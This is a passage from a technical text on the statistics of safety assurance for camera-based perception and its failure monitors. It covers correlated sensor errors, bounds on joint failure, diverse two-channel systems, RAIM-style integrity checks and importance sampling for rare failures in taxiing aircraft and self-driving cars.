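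Giving the networks different views worked better. Five networks each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a crude imitation of separate sensors, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. Each network classified 70% to 82% of the digits correctly. All five were wrong on about 3%, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Real cameras, radars and laser scanners differ more than five viewing angles do, so their errors may be less correlated, but these experiments do not show by how much.

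### What dependence costs in test driving

Berk and colleagues calculated how dependence between sensor errors affects the testing of a car with three identical sensors. Perception fails when at least two sensors make an error, and the target is at most one such failure in 10 million hours. If the errors are independent, each sensor can be fairly unreliable, and a short test of each is enough. Each sensor must come closer to meeting the target on its own as their errors coincide more often.

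| Correlation between sensor errors | Error-free test driving needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 0.25 | about 11 million hours |
| 0.58 | about 17 million hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The rows for 0.25 and 0.58 come from applying Berk and colleagues' model to the correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for different viewing angles and for separately trained letter networks. At 0.58, the second and third sensors reduce the test driving by only about a tenth. Even a correlation of 0.0001 multiplies the 40 hours by almost 150.

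Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar result for labelled camera images. In their most favourable case, it takes 1.5 trillion images to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Two independent perception systems would reduce this to 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 between them, the number is 37 billion.

Berk and colleagues assumed the correlations in their calculation rather than measuring them. They expect that demonstrating a low correlation would itself take a lot of test driving, but they did not calculate how much.

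### Measuring the dependence

The simplest measure for a perception network and its predictor is the miss rate divided by the share of all demands on which the predictor raises no alarm. This ratio is 0 for a perfect predictor and 1 for one that raises alarms at random. The counts in earlier sections give a ratio of 0.80 for TaxiNet's guard, which let through 65.7% of misread headings and 82.1% of all images, and 0.88 for the three runway monitors of Dario and colleagues together.

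An overall ratio can hide conditions in which the predictor doesn't help. When the aircraft's true heading was to the left, TaxiNet's guard passed 97.8% of the misread headings and 94.8% of all images. The resulting ratio of 1.03 is slightly worse than the 1.00 expected from random alarms, though with only 91 misread headings the difference could be due to chance.

Correlation is a less suitable measure when the two components have different failure rates. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program 20 failed on every input where program 8 failed, but their correlation was only 0.59 because program 20 also failed on 613 other inputs. The miss rate, which measures the share of program 8's failures that program 20 would miss as a checker, was 100%.

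All these measures become unreliable when failures are few. Suppose two components each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and engineers hope to claim a joint failure probability near 1 in a million. They have to show that the correlation between failures is at most about 0.001, and even that value would double the joint probability to about 2 in a million. Under a formula that Gottschalk and colleagues derive, showing this takes about 2.7 million demands, nearly as many as the 3 million needed for a direct test with no joint failures.

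Their formula also underestimates how many demands are needed, because it relies on an approximation that works only when there are many joint failures. Independent components would produce only two or three in 2.7 million demands. With exact confidence bounds, engineers would need about 6 million demands with no more than 6 joint failures.

The ratio in the fog example is just as hard to estimate. Suppose engineers test the original system on 10,000 independent images in the usual mix of weather:

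| Weather | Images | Failures | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 10 | 0 |
| Fog | 100 | 20 | 12 |

The joint probability is 0.12%. All 10 failures in clear weather were detected. If the miss rate there is taken to be zero, the joint probability is 67 times the product of the averages. But 10 detections out of 10 are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 26%, which would make the joint probability about 0.15% and the ratio only about 1.9. The true ratio in this example is 7.5. The same 10,000 images give a 95% upper bound of 0.19% on the joint probability, without any estimate of dependence.

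## Bounds that do not assume independence

Engineers often have a good estimate of each component's failure rate, from a supplier or a separate test campaign, but too few joint failures to estimate their rate directly. They then have to combine the two separate rates. Multiplying them is easiest, but this assumes independence and can be badly wrong for a perception network and its predictor. Other rules give a valid upper limit, but it is higher or takes more work to justify.

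### The argument for multiplying

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) argues for giving a self-driving car two separate sensing channels. One uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and the car can drive using either channel alone. If each channel fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability p².

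Weast's target is at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, which nobody can demonstrate by driving a single system. With two channels, each needs to reach only one failure in 10,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 cars could show in a few months. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by the paper's own figure for humans of one injury accident in 50,000 hours.

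Multiplying two hourly rates gives the chance that both channels fail at some point in the same hour, but how often the failures overlap also depends on how long they last. If the failures were independent and lasted one second each, they would overlap about once in 180 billion hours, but that figure depends more on the independence assumption than on the car.

Suppose 1 camera failure in 100 has a cause that also blinds the radar and lidar, such as a thick layer of wet snow on the front of the car. Joint failures then occur about once in a million hours, which is a hundred times the rate given by the product and ten times the target rate. Using different sensors makes shared causes less common, but the argument holds only if they are almost absent, and testing each channel separately cannot show that.

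Some developers use redundant channels without relaxing the requirements on each one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the architecture of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which computes safety constraints separately from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. The framework still requires every channel to keep its original level of integrity.

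### When nothing is known about the dependence

Two events can happen together only when the rarer one happens. The probability of both is therefore at most the smaller of their two probabilities, however the events depend on each other.

In the example with fog on 1% of demands, perception fails on 0.299% of demands. The predictor would miss a failure on 5.55% of demands, including those on which perception works. The joint probability cannot exceed the smaller of these rates, so it is at most 0.00299. The true value in the example is 0.00125, and the product of the two rates is 0.00017.

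The bound of 0.003 is the rate at which perception fails, so the predictor does nothing to lower it. The two rates alone cannot give a tighter bound, because the 5.55% of demands on which the predictor is blind could include every demand on which perception fails. The rule is more useful when the second component is very reliable. If a check against a ground beacon would miss a failure on only 1 demand in 100,000, undetected failures cannot be more common than that, however often the camera fails.

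The same rule applies to a series of errors over time. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a car that gets into danger only if its distance error exceeds a limit at each of several successive moments. In the worst case, which they call "all or nothing", whenever the least likely of these errors occurs, all the others occur too. If each of 20 frames has a 1% chance of such an error, the probability of errors in all 20 is 1 in 10⁴⁰ assuming independence, but can only be bounded at 1% without that assumption.

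### Using the conditions

Knowing how the predictor performs in each kind of weather allows a tighter bound. Every failure happens in some kind of weather, and in the fog example the predictor never misses more than 60% of failures in any of them. The joint probability is therefore at most

0.00299 × 0.6 = 0.0018.

This needs only the overall error rate and the worst miss rate. Engineers who also know how common each condition is, and how often perception fails in it, can add up the conditions:

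0.99 × 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00125.

As in the previous section, the sum is exact only if the miss rates describe real failures. If the rates were measured on failures staged evenly across all images, an overlooked condition can make the sum wrong. Suppose low sun affects 0.5% of demands, all recorded as clear weather, and the predictor misses 90% of failures in low sun. The average rates for clear weather remain 0.1% for errors and 5% for misses. The table shows which bounds still hold if perception fails on 10% or 18% of the low-sun demands.

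| Rule | Bound per million demands | 10% errors in low sun (true value 1,672) | 18% errors in low sun (true value 2,014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the averages | 166 | Too low | Too low |
| Sum over clear and fog | 1,250 | Too low | Too low |
| Worst miss rate for all failures | 1,794 | Holds | Too low |
| Smaller of the two rates | 2,990 | Holds | Holds |

The worst-condition rule has some slack because it treats clear weather as if it were fog. In the milder case, this slack happens to cover the effect of low sun, but that is not guaranteed.

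A condition that never occurred in the tests is a worse problem, because its failures are also missing from the overall error rate, so even the last row can be too low. The cautious remedy is to count every demand in untested conditions as an undetected failure, as Kläs and colleagues did in their stop-sign example. If it snows on 1 demand in 1,000 and the tests included no snow, each bound rises by 0.001. The sum over conditions rises from 0.00125 to 0.00225, so a few days of testing in snow may lower the bound more than months of testing in the sun.

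When the joint data exist, counting undetected failures directly gives a tighter bound than these rules. In the 10,000-image test from the previous section, the predictor missed 12 of the 20 failures in fog. With 97.5% confidence in each factor, the worst-condition rule gives a bound of about 0.35%, while counting undetected failures in the same images gives 0.19%. The rules are useful when engineers can measure the miss rate in fog on a much larger set of failures from other sources.

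### Assuming that dependence is limited

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, take a middle course between independence and no assumption at all. They call two failures "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

Independence corresponds to c = 1, and in the fog example c is about 7.5.

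Their car has three sensing subsystems and follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a danger or report one that does not exist, which they call a ghost. The combined system misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, and each pair misses together with probability at most cp², then the combined system misses with probability at most 3cp², because there are three pairs. The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp².

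The target is one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 examples per subsystem are enough, instead of a billion for the whole system. With c = 1, the formula allows each subsystem one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours, and demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 hours without a mistake. The method appears at first to tolerate considerable dependence, because the required testing grows with the square root of c, so c = 10 raises it to about 730,000 hours.

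The trouble is that c grows as the components improve. For two components that each fail with probability p and whose failures have correlation ρ,

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p.

If each subsystem makes one mistake in 77,000 hours, a correlation of only 0.01 makes c about 780, and the combined system misses its target by the same factor. To meet the target at that correlation, each subsystem would need about 180 million hours of driving without a mistake. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.25 even between networks given images of digits from different angles.

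The fog example shows why c grows. Suppose engineers improve both components until neither ever fails in clear weather. The joint probability falls only from 0.00125 to 0.0012, because most undetected failures happened in fog. But the average error rate falls to 0.2% and the average miss rate to 0.6%, so c rises from 7.5 to 100. Anyone who kept the old value of c would calculate a joint probability of 0.00009, about 13 times too low.

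Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no measured value of c, but argue from the physics of the sensors that it should be small. Radar works in bad weather. Metal objects can cause radar errors but seldom affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect ghosts, which are false objects caused by reflections from droplets. Their analysis counts misses and ghosts separately. They add that the lidar's ghosts will make the car drive slowly in fog, so an unnecessary emergency stop is less dangerous.

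These are good reasons to combine different sensors, but they do not give a value for c. Fog can also weaken a lidar's signal so much that the lidar misses the same object as the camera. A mistake in a shared map or in shared training labels can cause errors in every subsystem in any weather.

Testing the predictor in each condition could give a value for c. If the predictor never misses more than 60% of failures in any condition and misses 5.55% on average, c is at most 60/5.55, or 10.8. This is the worst-condition rule in another form, and it is equally vulnerable to overlooked conditions. The other way to bound c is to count joint failures, but, like bounding a correlation, this takes about as much testing as a direct test of the whole system.

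Two of the three authors, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, have since written that a long mean time between failures is critical but not sufficient (*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, 2024). They also require the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks and to state openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

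Probabilities can be multiplied for one kind of monitor, one simple enough that its design may be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from a practical problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and assessors might believe, without being certain, that its design has no faults.

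Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. (They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can analyse separately.) Now let perception be the complex channel and let a simple monitor check it. A perfect monitor never misses a failure, so an undetected failure requires both a perception failure and an imperfect monitor:

P(failure and silent) ≤ P(perception fails and monitor is imperfect).

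The right-hand side is a product:

P(perception fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

The second step resembles the independence assumption that failed for fog, but it concerns a different pair of events. Although fog can make a monitor miss a failure, it cannot change whether the monitor contained a fault when it left the factory.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this with two urns. One contains every demand the system could meet, with a black ball for each demand on which the complex channel fails. The other contains every program the developers might have written for the simple channel, with a black ball for each imperfect program. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other. Two ordinary channels, however, both receive the same demand from the first urn, and a hard demand makes both more likely to fail.

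In the budget for one run, perception fails in 1 run in 100 and undetected failures may occur in at most 5 runs per 100,000. A monitor with at most a 0.5% probability of being imperfect would meet this limit. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities between 1% and 0.01% credible for simple, formally verified software.

The result is an average over the assessors' uncertainty, not a failure rate that anyone would observe. There is a 99.5% probability that the monitor is perfect and no failures go undetected. There is a 0.5% probability that it has a fault, in which case every aircraft that carries it has, at worst, an undetected failure in 1 run in 100. A regulator may accept the same average more readily for a single reactor than for a large fleet with identical software.

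Assessors don't know the two probabilities exactly, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. If perception fails more often than expected, for example, the developers may have misunderstood the task when they specified the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for such common causes and assuming that the system always fails if one is present. The bound becomes roughly

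C + P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

With their example values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel and 1 in 100 for the simple one, the total is 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear regulators recommend claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

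For assessors who prefer confidence levels, Littlewood and Rushby cite Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that the complex channel fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple channel has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. This holds no matter how the two doubts depend on each other.

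### Why learned predictors seldom qualify

A single miss in testing proves that a monitor is imperfect. TaxiNet's guard missed 2,190 misread headings, so its probability of being imperfect is 1, and the bound reduces to the network's error rate. Most learned predictors have a published miss rate above zero, so they are ruled out for the same reason. Retraining after a miss does not restore the claim. Littlewood and Rushby require developers to replace the whole channel if a test in the final assessment reveals a failure.

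A record of no misses so far is weak evidence that a predictor is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report that, in the worst case, confidence in perfection does not rise even after infinitely many successful tests, because a program with a tiny failure rate could also have passed them all. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof that the predictor meets its specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a worn centre line looks like to a camera.

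Engineers might prove that a monitor raises an alarm whenever an image's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, but the proof would not show whether the position estimate is wrong. A large reconstruction error accompanies a wrong estimate for some images and not for others. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between the monitored property and the real event as a matter of reliability, to which the idea of perfection does not apply.

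They illustrate the gap with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. An onboard monitor detected data bus faults by checking whether the readings were physically plausible, and its designers had considered roll rates above 40 degrees per second implausible. The stalled aircraft exceeded that rate, so the monitor registered a bus fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The software did what its specification required, so proving it correct would not have prevented the reset.

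A monitor has a better chance of qualifying if it compares numbers by a simple rule. For the taxiing aircraft, it could raise an alarm whenever the camera and satellite positioning give distances from the centre line that differ by more than half a metre. Engineers can verify such a comparison completely, but the satellite position and the taxiway map could still contain errors. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for failures of any equipment that the monitor shares with the main system. If the monitor used the camera image, that term would include every scene in which the image lacks the necessary information, and it would probably dominate the bound.

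*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) builds on a similar division for self-driving cars. A verifiable safety layer runs beside the learned one, and the proof assumes that the safety layer is fault-free within its verified domain. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, this sets the probability of imperfection to zero. The guarantee covers only the functions that the safety layer checks. It excludes lane detection, for instance, though the car needs the lane position to judge whether an obstacle is in its way.

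Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some very small number ε, and prove that

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + P(complex channel fails) × q,

where q is the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect. The first term is the smaller-rate bound again, since two channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. They suggest choosing ε so that a quasi-perfect channel would probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor that needs a shutdown about 100 times in 50 years, this gives an ε of about 1 in 10,000.

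Testing can support a claim of quasi-perfection. If perception fails on 0.3% of demands, ε is 1 in 100,000 and q is 1%, the bound is about 4 in 100,000. But the fog predictor would miss a failure on 5.55% of demands, which is more than 5,000 times ε.

### Independence from an error model

Satellite navigation offers another way to multiply probabilities. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), an aircraft's receiver measures its distance to more satellites than it needs to calculate its position, so it can check whether the measurements agree. It calculates the position that best fits the measurements and raises an alarm if the remaining disagreement, called the residual, is too large.

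The dangerous event is a wrong position with a small residual. Its probability is the integrity risk:

P(position error exceeds its limit and residual is below its threshold).

This is equivalent to the joint probability that perception fails and the predictor raises no alarm. In RAIM, however, engineers can calculate it from a model of the measurement errors.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft has a camera on each wing, and each camera gives its own reading of the distance from the centre line. The best estimate is the average of the two readings, and the residual is their difference. If the two errors are v₁ and v₂, the average is wrong by (v₁ + v₂)/2 and the residual is v₁ − v₂. When the errors are independent and have equal variance, their sum and difference have zero covariance. If the errors are also Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, so the size of the residual gives no information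 about the ordinary error in the average.

The general proof has the same form. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write the measurements as z = Hx + v + f. Here x is the unknown position, the matrix H describes how each measurement depends on it, v is noise scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and f is a fault. The least-squares estimate is H†z, where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. This gives

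estimation error = H†(v + f), residual = (I − HH†)(v + f).

The covariance of the error and the residual is H†(I − HH†) = H† − H†HH†, which is zero because H†H = I. If the noise is Gaussian, they are therefore independent for any fixed fault, and the joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities.

The result depends on the errors following a bell curve. If each camera were always wrong by exactly 1 metre, to the left or right at random, the sum and difference of their errors would still have zero covariance. But whenever both cameras erred to the same side, their average would be off by a metre and their difference would be zero.

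A fault shifts both the estimate and the residual. Suppose the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the average may be wrong by at most 2 metres, and the alarm sounds when the readings differ by more than 2 metres. A fault now adds a fixed amount to one camera's reading:

| Size of fault | Average wrong by over 2 m | No alarm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.001% | 92% | 0.001% |
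| 2 m | 0.23% | 50% | 0.12% |
| 3 m | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0.62% |
| 4 m | 50% | 0.23% | 0.12% |
| 5 m | 92% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Small faults do little harm and large ones set off the alarm, so the worst fault is about 3 metres. If the bound uses this size, engineers need to know how often faults occur but not how large they are.

They then add up the possible faults, which the RAIM literature calls fault hypotheses:

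sum over hypotheses of P(hypothesis) × P(error too large and no alarm, given that hypothesis) ≤ allowed risk − risk from unmonitored faults.

If each camera has a fault in 1 image in 1,000, the two single-camera hypotheses contribute 2 × 0.001 × 0.0062, or about 12 in a million. The case without a fault adds almost nothing. If the cameras' faults are independent, both cameras are faulty in 1 image in a million, and engineers can count all of those faults as undetected.

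Dependence between the cameras affects that last figure. If low sun shifts both readings by the same 3 metres in 1 image in 10,000, the difference between them stays small and the alarm does not sound. This single cause adds about 100 undetected failures per million images, eight times as many as all single-camera faults contribute. Under the Gaussian model, the ordinary noise in the estimate is independent of the noise in the residual, but this does not imply that faults in the two cameras are independent.

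During flight, the receiver solves the inequality for the smallest error limit it can guarantee with the satellites now in view. This limit is called the protection level. If it is below the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre, the crew may use the position. Otherwise the system signals that it is unavailable, and the crew has to rely on other instruments.

### Runway corners instead of satellites

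*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the RAIM check to a camera on a landing aircraft. A neural network marks known points in the image, such as the corners of the runway, and estimates the uncertainty of each. A solver then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these points. If the marked points do not match the known shape of the runway from any viewpoint, the residual is large and the system rejects the image.

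They added the check because the network's own uncertainty is reliable only on images like those it was trained on. On unfamiliar images, the network may be confident and badly wrong. On their runway images, the uncertainties were well calibrated and the check could reject faulty outputs. But detecting some faults does not bound the rate of undetected ones. Bruvik and colleagues bounded that rate by deriving protection levels for all six quantities, three for position and three for orientation, and calculated them for an example runway.

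Four corners give eight image coordinates for the six unknowns of position and orientation, so the measurements can be inconsistent in only two dimensions. If another instrument supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain and the measurements can be inconsistent in five dimensions. With only the four corners, the system cannot drop a suspect corner and keep checking, because the other three give exactly six coordinates and fit some position and orientation perfectly.

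Any fault that looks like a change of viewpoint leaves the residual unchanged. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the four points are consistent with each other and the solver returns a position over the wrong runway. Bruvik and colleagues note that the protection level would be infinite if the method allowed for every possible fault. It is finite only because engineers list which faults can occur and how likely each is.

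For satellites, a list of fault hypotheses often starts with faults in one satellite at a time, such as a jump in its clock. The runway corners, however, all come from one image and one network. Glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar runway can shift several corners at once, so the hypothesis that all the corners are wrong together may be among the most likely. The noise model can include a known correlation between the horizontal and vertical errors of one corner, but it also treats different corners as independent, even though motion blur would affect them all.

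The Gaussian assumption is hardest to check for large errors, which matter most for safety. Valentin and colleagues justify it partly by the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small independent errors is approximately Gaussian, and partly by the good calibration they measured. Both arguments are strongest for ordinary errors. Suppose 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a distribution five times as wide. A calibration plot would look almost the same, but errors of more than five standard deviations would be about 550 times as common as under the Gaussian model.

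Bruvik and colleagues leave it to future work to validate the fault rate per corner and the calibration on real runway images. Engineers would also need a rate for faults that move all the corners together. Because these faults may leave no trace in the residual, engineers would have to find the rate by comparing the estimates with the aircraft's true position. To show that such faults occur in at most 1 image in 10 million, they would need about 30 million independent images without one.

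## Testing for failures too rare to count

Some safety targets are so strict that a test of realistic length will probably contain no undetected failures. Engineers can produce failures artificially or add evidence from before the test, but the bound then depends on assumptions that the test can hardly check.

### How much testing a tiny probability takes

The 3/n rule gives the number of clean runs needed. The last column assumes that one aircraft taxis day and night and that each run lasts five minutes:

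| Joint probability per run | Clean runs needed | Time for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the budget for one run) | 60,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 28.5 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 28,500 years |

The last row is more reasonable than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

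Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 1 in a billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran in parallel, the first failure would occur after 114 years on average. For cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, use the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. Demonstrating with 95% confidence that cars meet this benchmark would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of nonstop driving by 100 cars. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

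Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli use data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, which only another long test could rule out. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk because it can change the output for any image.

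They also calculate that someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a given period without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without one. An aircraft with 60,000 failure-free runs therefore has even odds of completing the next 60,000 without failure.

Some systems can be tested faster than they operate. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could be tested to their target in 16 days. A flight control system that receives ten inputs per second has no such idle time to skip. For the taxiing aircraft, 10,000 simulators running in parallel at normal speed could complete 3 billion runs in about three years. It is harder to show that undetected failures are as common in the simulator as on a real taxiway.

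### Sampling the hard cases more often

Importance sampling tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in service, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in service and q(x) its probability in the test. With N test runs, the estimate is

joint probability ≈ (1/N) × sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs with an undetected failure.

Suppose low sun on a wet taxiway occurs in 1 run in 10,000, and 1% of those runs contain an undetected failure. If there are no undetected failures in other conditions, the probability of an undetected failure in any given run is 1 in a million. Engineers run 10,000 simulations, half of them with low sun on a wet taxiway. Each of these 5,000 runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of them will contain an undetected failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or 1 in a million. Ordinary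 sampling would need about 50 million runs to find as many.

The other 5,000 runs, in ordinary conditions, each have a weight of about 2. A single undetected failure among them would raise the estimate to about 200 in a million. Suppose undetected failures occur in 1 ordinary run in 100,000. The true joint probability is then 11 in a million, but there is a 95% chance that the 5,000 ordinary runs contain no undetected failures. In that case, the estimate stays near 1 in a million, and the calculated standard error, about 14%, does not reflect the missing failures.

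If 5,000 ordinary runs produce no undetected failures, engineers can conclude with 97.5% confidence only that such failures occur in at most 0.074% of ordinary runs. The overall bound is therefore about 740 in a million, worse than the 300 in a million from 10,000 failure-free runs sampled in the usual way. To claim 1 in a million, engineers would still need more than 3 million failure-free ordinary runs, or a reason from outside the test to believe that ordinary conditions are safe.

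To set the weights, engineers also need to know how common each situation is. If low sun on a wet taxiway is three times as common as they think, their estimate is a third of what it should be. Recordings of normal operation can supply these frequencies. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, extracted more than 16,000 hazardous situations from drone recordings of German motorways, counting any moment when a collision could be less than 5 seconds away. In the distribution they fitted, a hazard lasts 4.2 seconds on average.

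They combined such data with assumed failure rates for perception and safety monitors, and found that these components can fail more often than the car is allowed to crash, because many failures happen when there is no hazard. Their model assumes that overlooked hazards last about as long as other hazards, though they acknowledge that the overlooked ones may be a different and harder kind.

### Learning where to sample

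Engineers may not know which sequence of errors in a long run leads to harm. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used an algorithm to find such sequences. They simulated a car that follows another at 70 kilometres per hour and has to brake when the car ahead stops abruptly. They counted a gap of less than 2 metres as a crash.

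The simulator uses a perception error model instead of rendering camera images. The model is a small neural network that predicts how likely the real detector is to detect the car ahead. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 objects in real traffic photographs. Its inputs are the vehicle's type, position and angle, and how much of the vehicle is hidden.

The algorithm runs 100 simulations and ranks them by how close they came to a crash. It then adjusts the sampling so that runs like the most dangerous ones become more common, and repeats the process ten times. In the final version, the detector works almost normally at safe distances and misses the other car more often as the gap closes. Another 100 simulations, weighted as above, provide the estimate. The table shows averages over ten repetitions:

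| Sampling method | Simulations for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Detector misses half the time | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector misses half the time | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Making the detector miss half the time produced the most crashes and by far the worst estimate. Most of these crashes include many misses at distances where the real detector almost never fails, so their weights are practically zero. The estimate then depends on a few runs with much larger weights, and a small sample rarely contains the runs that contribute most. With ten times as many simulations, the estimate rose 18,000-fold and was still far below the learned one. The standard error of the smaller test was only 18% of its estimate,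 even though that estimate was apparently too low by a factor of about 10³³.

The learned estimate of 5 in 10¹⁵ applies to the error model, not to a real car. It assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, as does Salay and colleagues' calculation for stopped cars. If the detector instead never recognises 1 car in a million, the true probability is about 200 million times higher. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road, and they list a well-calibrated error model as a core assumption.

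There are two other ways to reach rare failures. Multilevel splitting starts from the simulations that came closest to failure and varies them slightly to get closer still. If 1 run in 10 reaches each stage from the one before, six stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in a million. This suits long sequences of errors, but it takes many extra simulations, which is a problem when each one is slow. The other method is to study versions of the network from partway through training, which fail more often. This works only if the finished network fails in similar situations.

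### Searching for the joint event

The simulated car had no failure predictor. For a system that has one, searching only for perception failures can favor conditions where the predictor catches almost all of them. Suppose that in dense fog perception fails in half of all runs, but the predictor misses 1 failure in 10,000. On worn paint in sunshine, perception fails in 2% of runs and the predictor misses half of the failures. A thousand runs in fog give about 500 failures, most likely none of them undetected, while a thousand runs on worn paint give about 20 failures, 10 of them undetected. An algorithm that looks for large perception errors would spend nearly all its runs in the fog.

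The search therefore needs a measure of how close a run came to the joint event. One option is to calculate two margins on a common scale and rank runs by the smaller one. The first margin is the amount by which the perception error exceeds the tolerance, and the second is the amount by which the anomaly score stays below the alarm threshold. A reading that is 10 metres off but sets off a strong alarm then ranks lower than a reading just inside the tolerance with a score just below the threshold. The exact formula may matter little, because three measures of closeness to a crash gave Innes and Ramamoorthy final estimates between 2 and 7 in 10¹⁵.

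The error model also has to produce the perception error and the anomaly score together. With two separate models, the simulation would treat their failures as independent among situations with the same inputs. If the inputs do not include the condition of the paint, for instance, the simulation will miss the runs in which worn paint causes a perception error that the predictor does not flag. Engineers can avoid this by training one model on paired records of both outputs from the same images.

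### Making failures on purpose

If perception fails in 1 run in 1,000, keeping the probability of an undetected failure to 1 in a million per run means that at most 1 in 1,000 failures can go undetected. Showing this takes about 3,000 perception failures, all of them detected. A target of 1 in a billion takes about 3 million failures. Engineers can produce that many failures by simulating bad weather, adding blur or fog to real photographs, or injecting faults, which means changing the perception output directly.

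The miss rate measured on these failures applies in service only if the predictor responds to real failures in the same way. Artificial fog may have a texture that real fog lacks, and if an anomaly detector reacts to that texture, the measured miss rate will be too low. If engineers add 3 metres to TaxiNet's estimate, the image and the neuron values stay normal. A predictor that checks either of them then has nothing to detect, so its measured miss rate is probably too high. However, the same injected fault is a fair test of a monitor that compares the camera-based estimate with satellite positioning.

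Bensalem and colleagues ask developers to argue rigorously that the gap between simulated and real data is closed. They warn that a photorealistic image is not necessarily like a real one. A predictor may respond to details people do not notice, such as sensor noise. A crude image can be good enough if it leads to the same perception error and anomaly score as the real scene.

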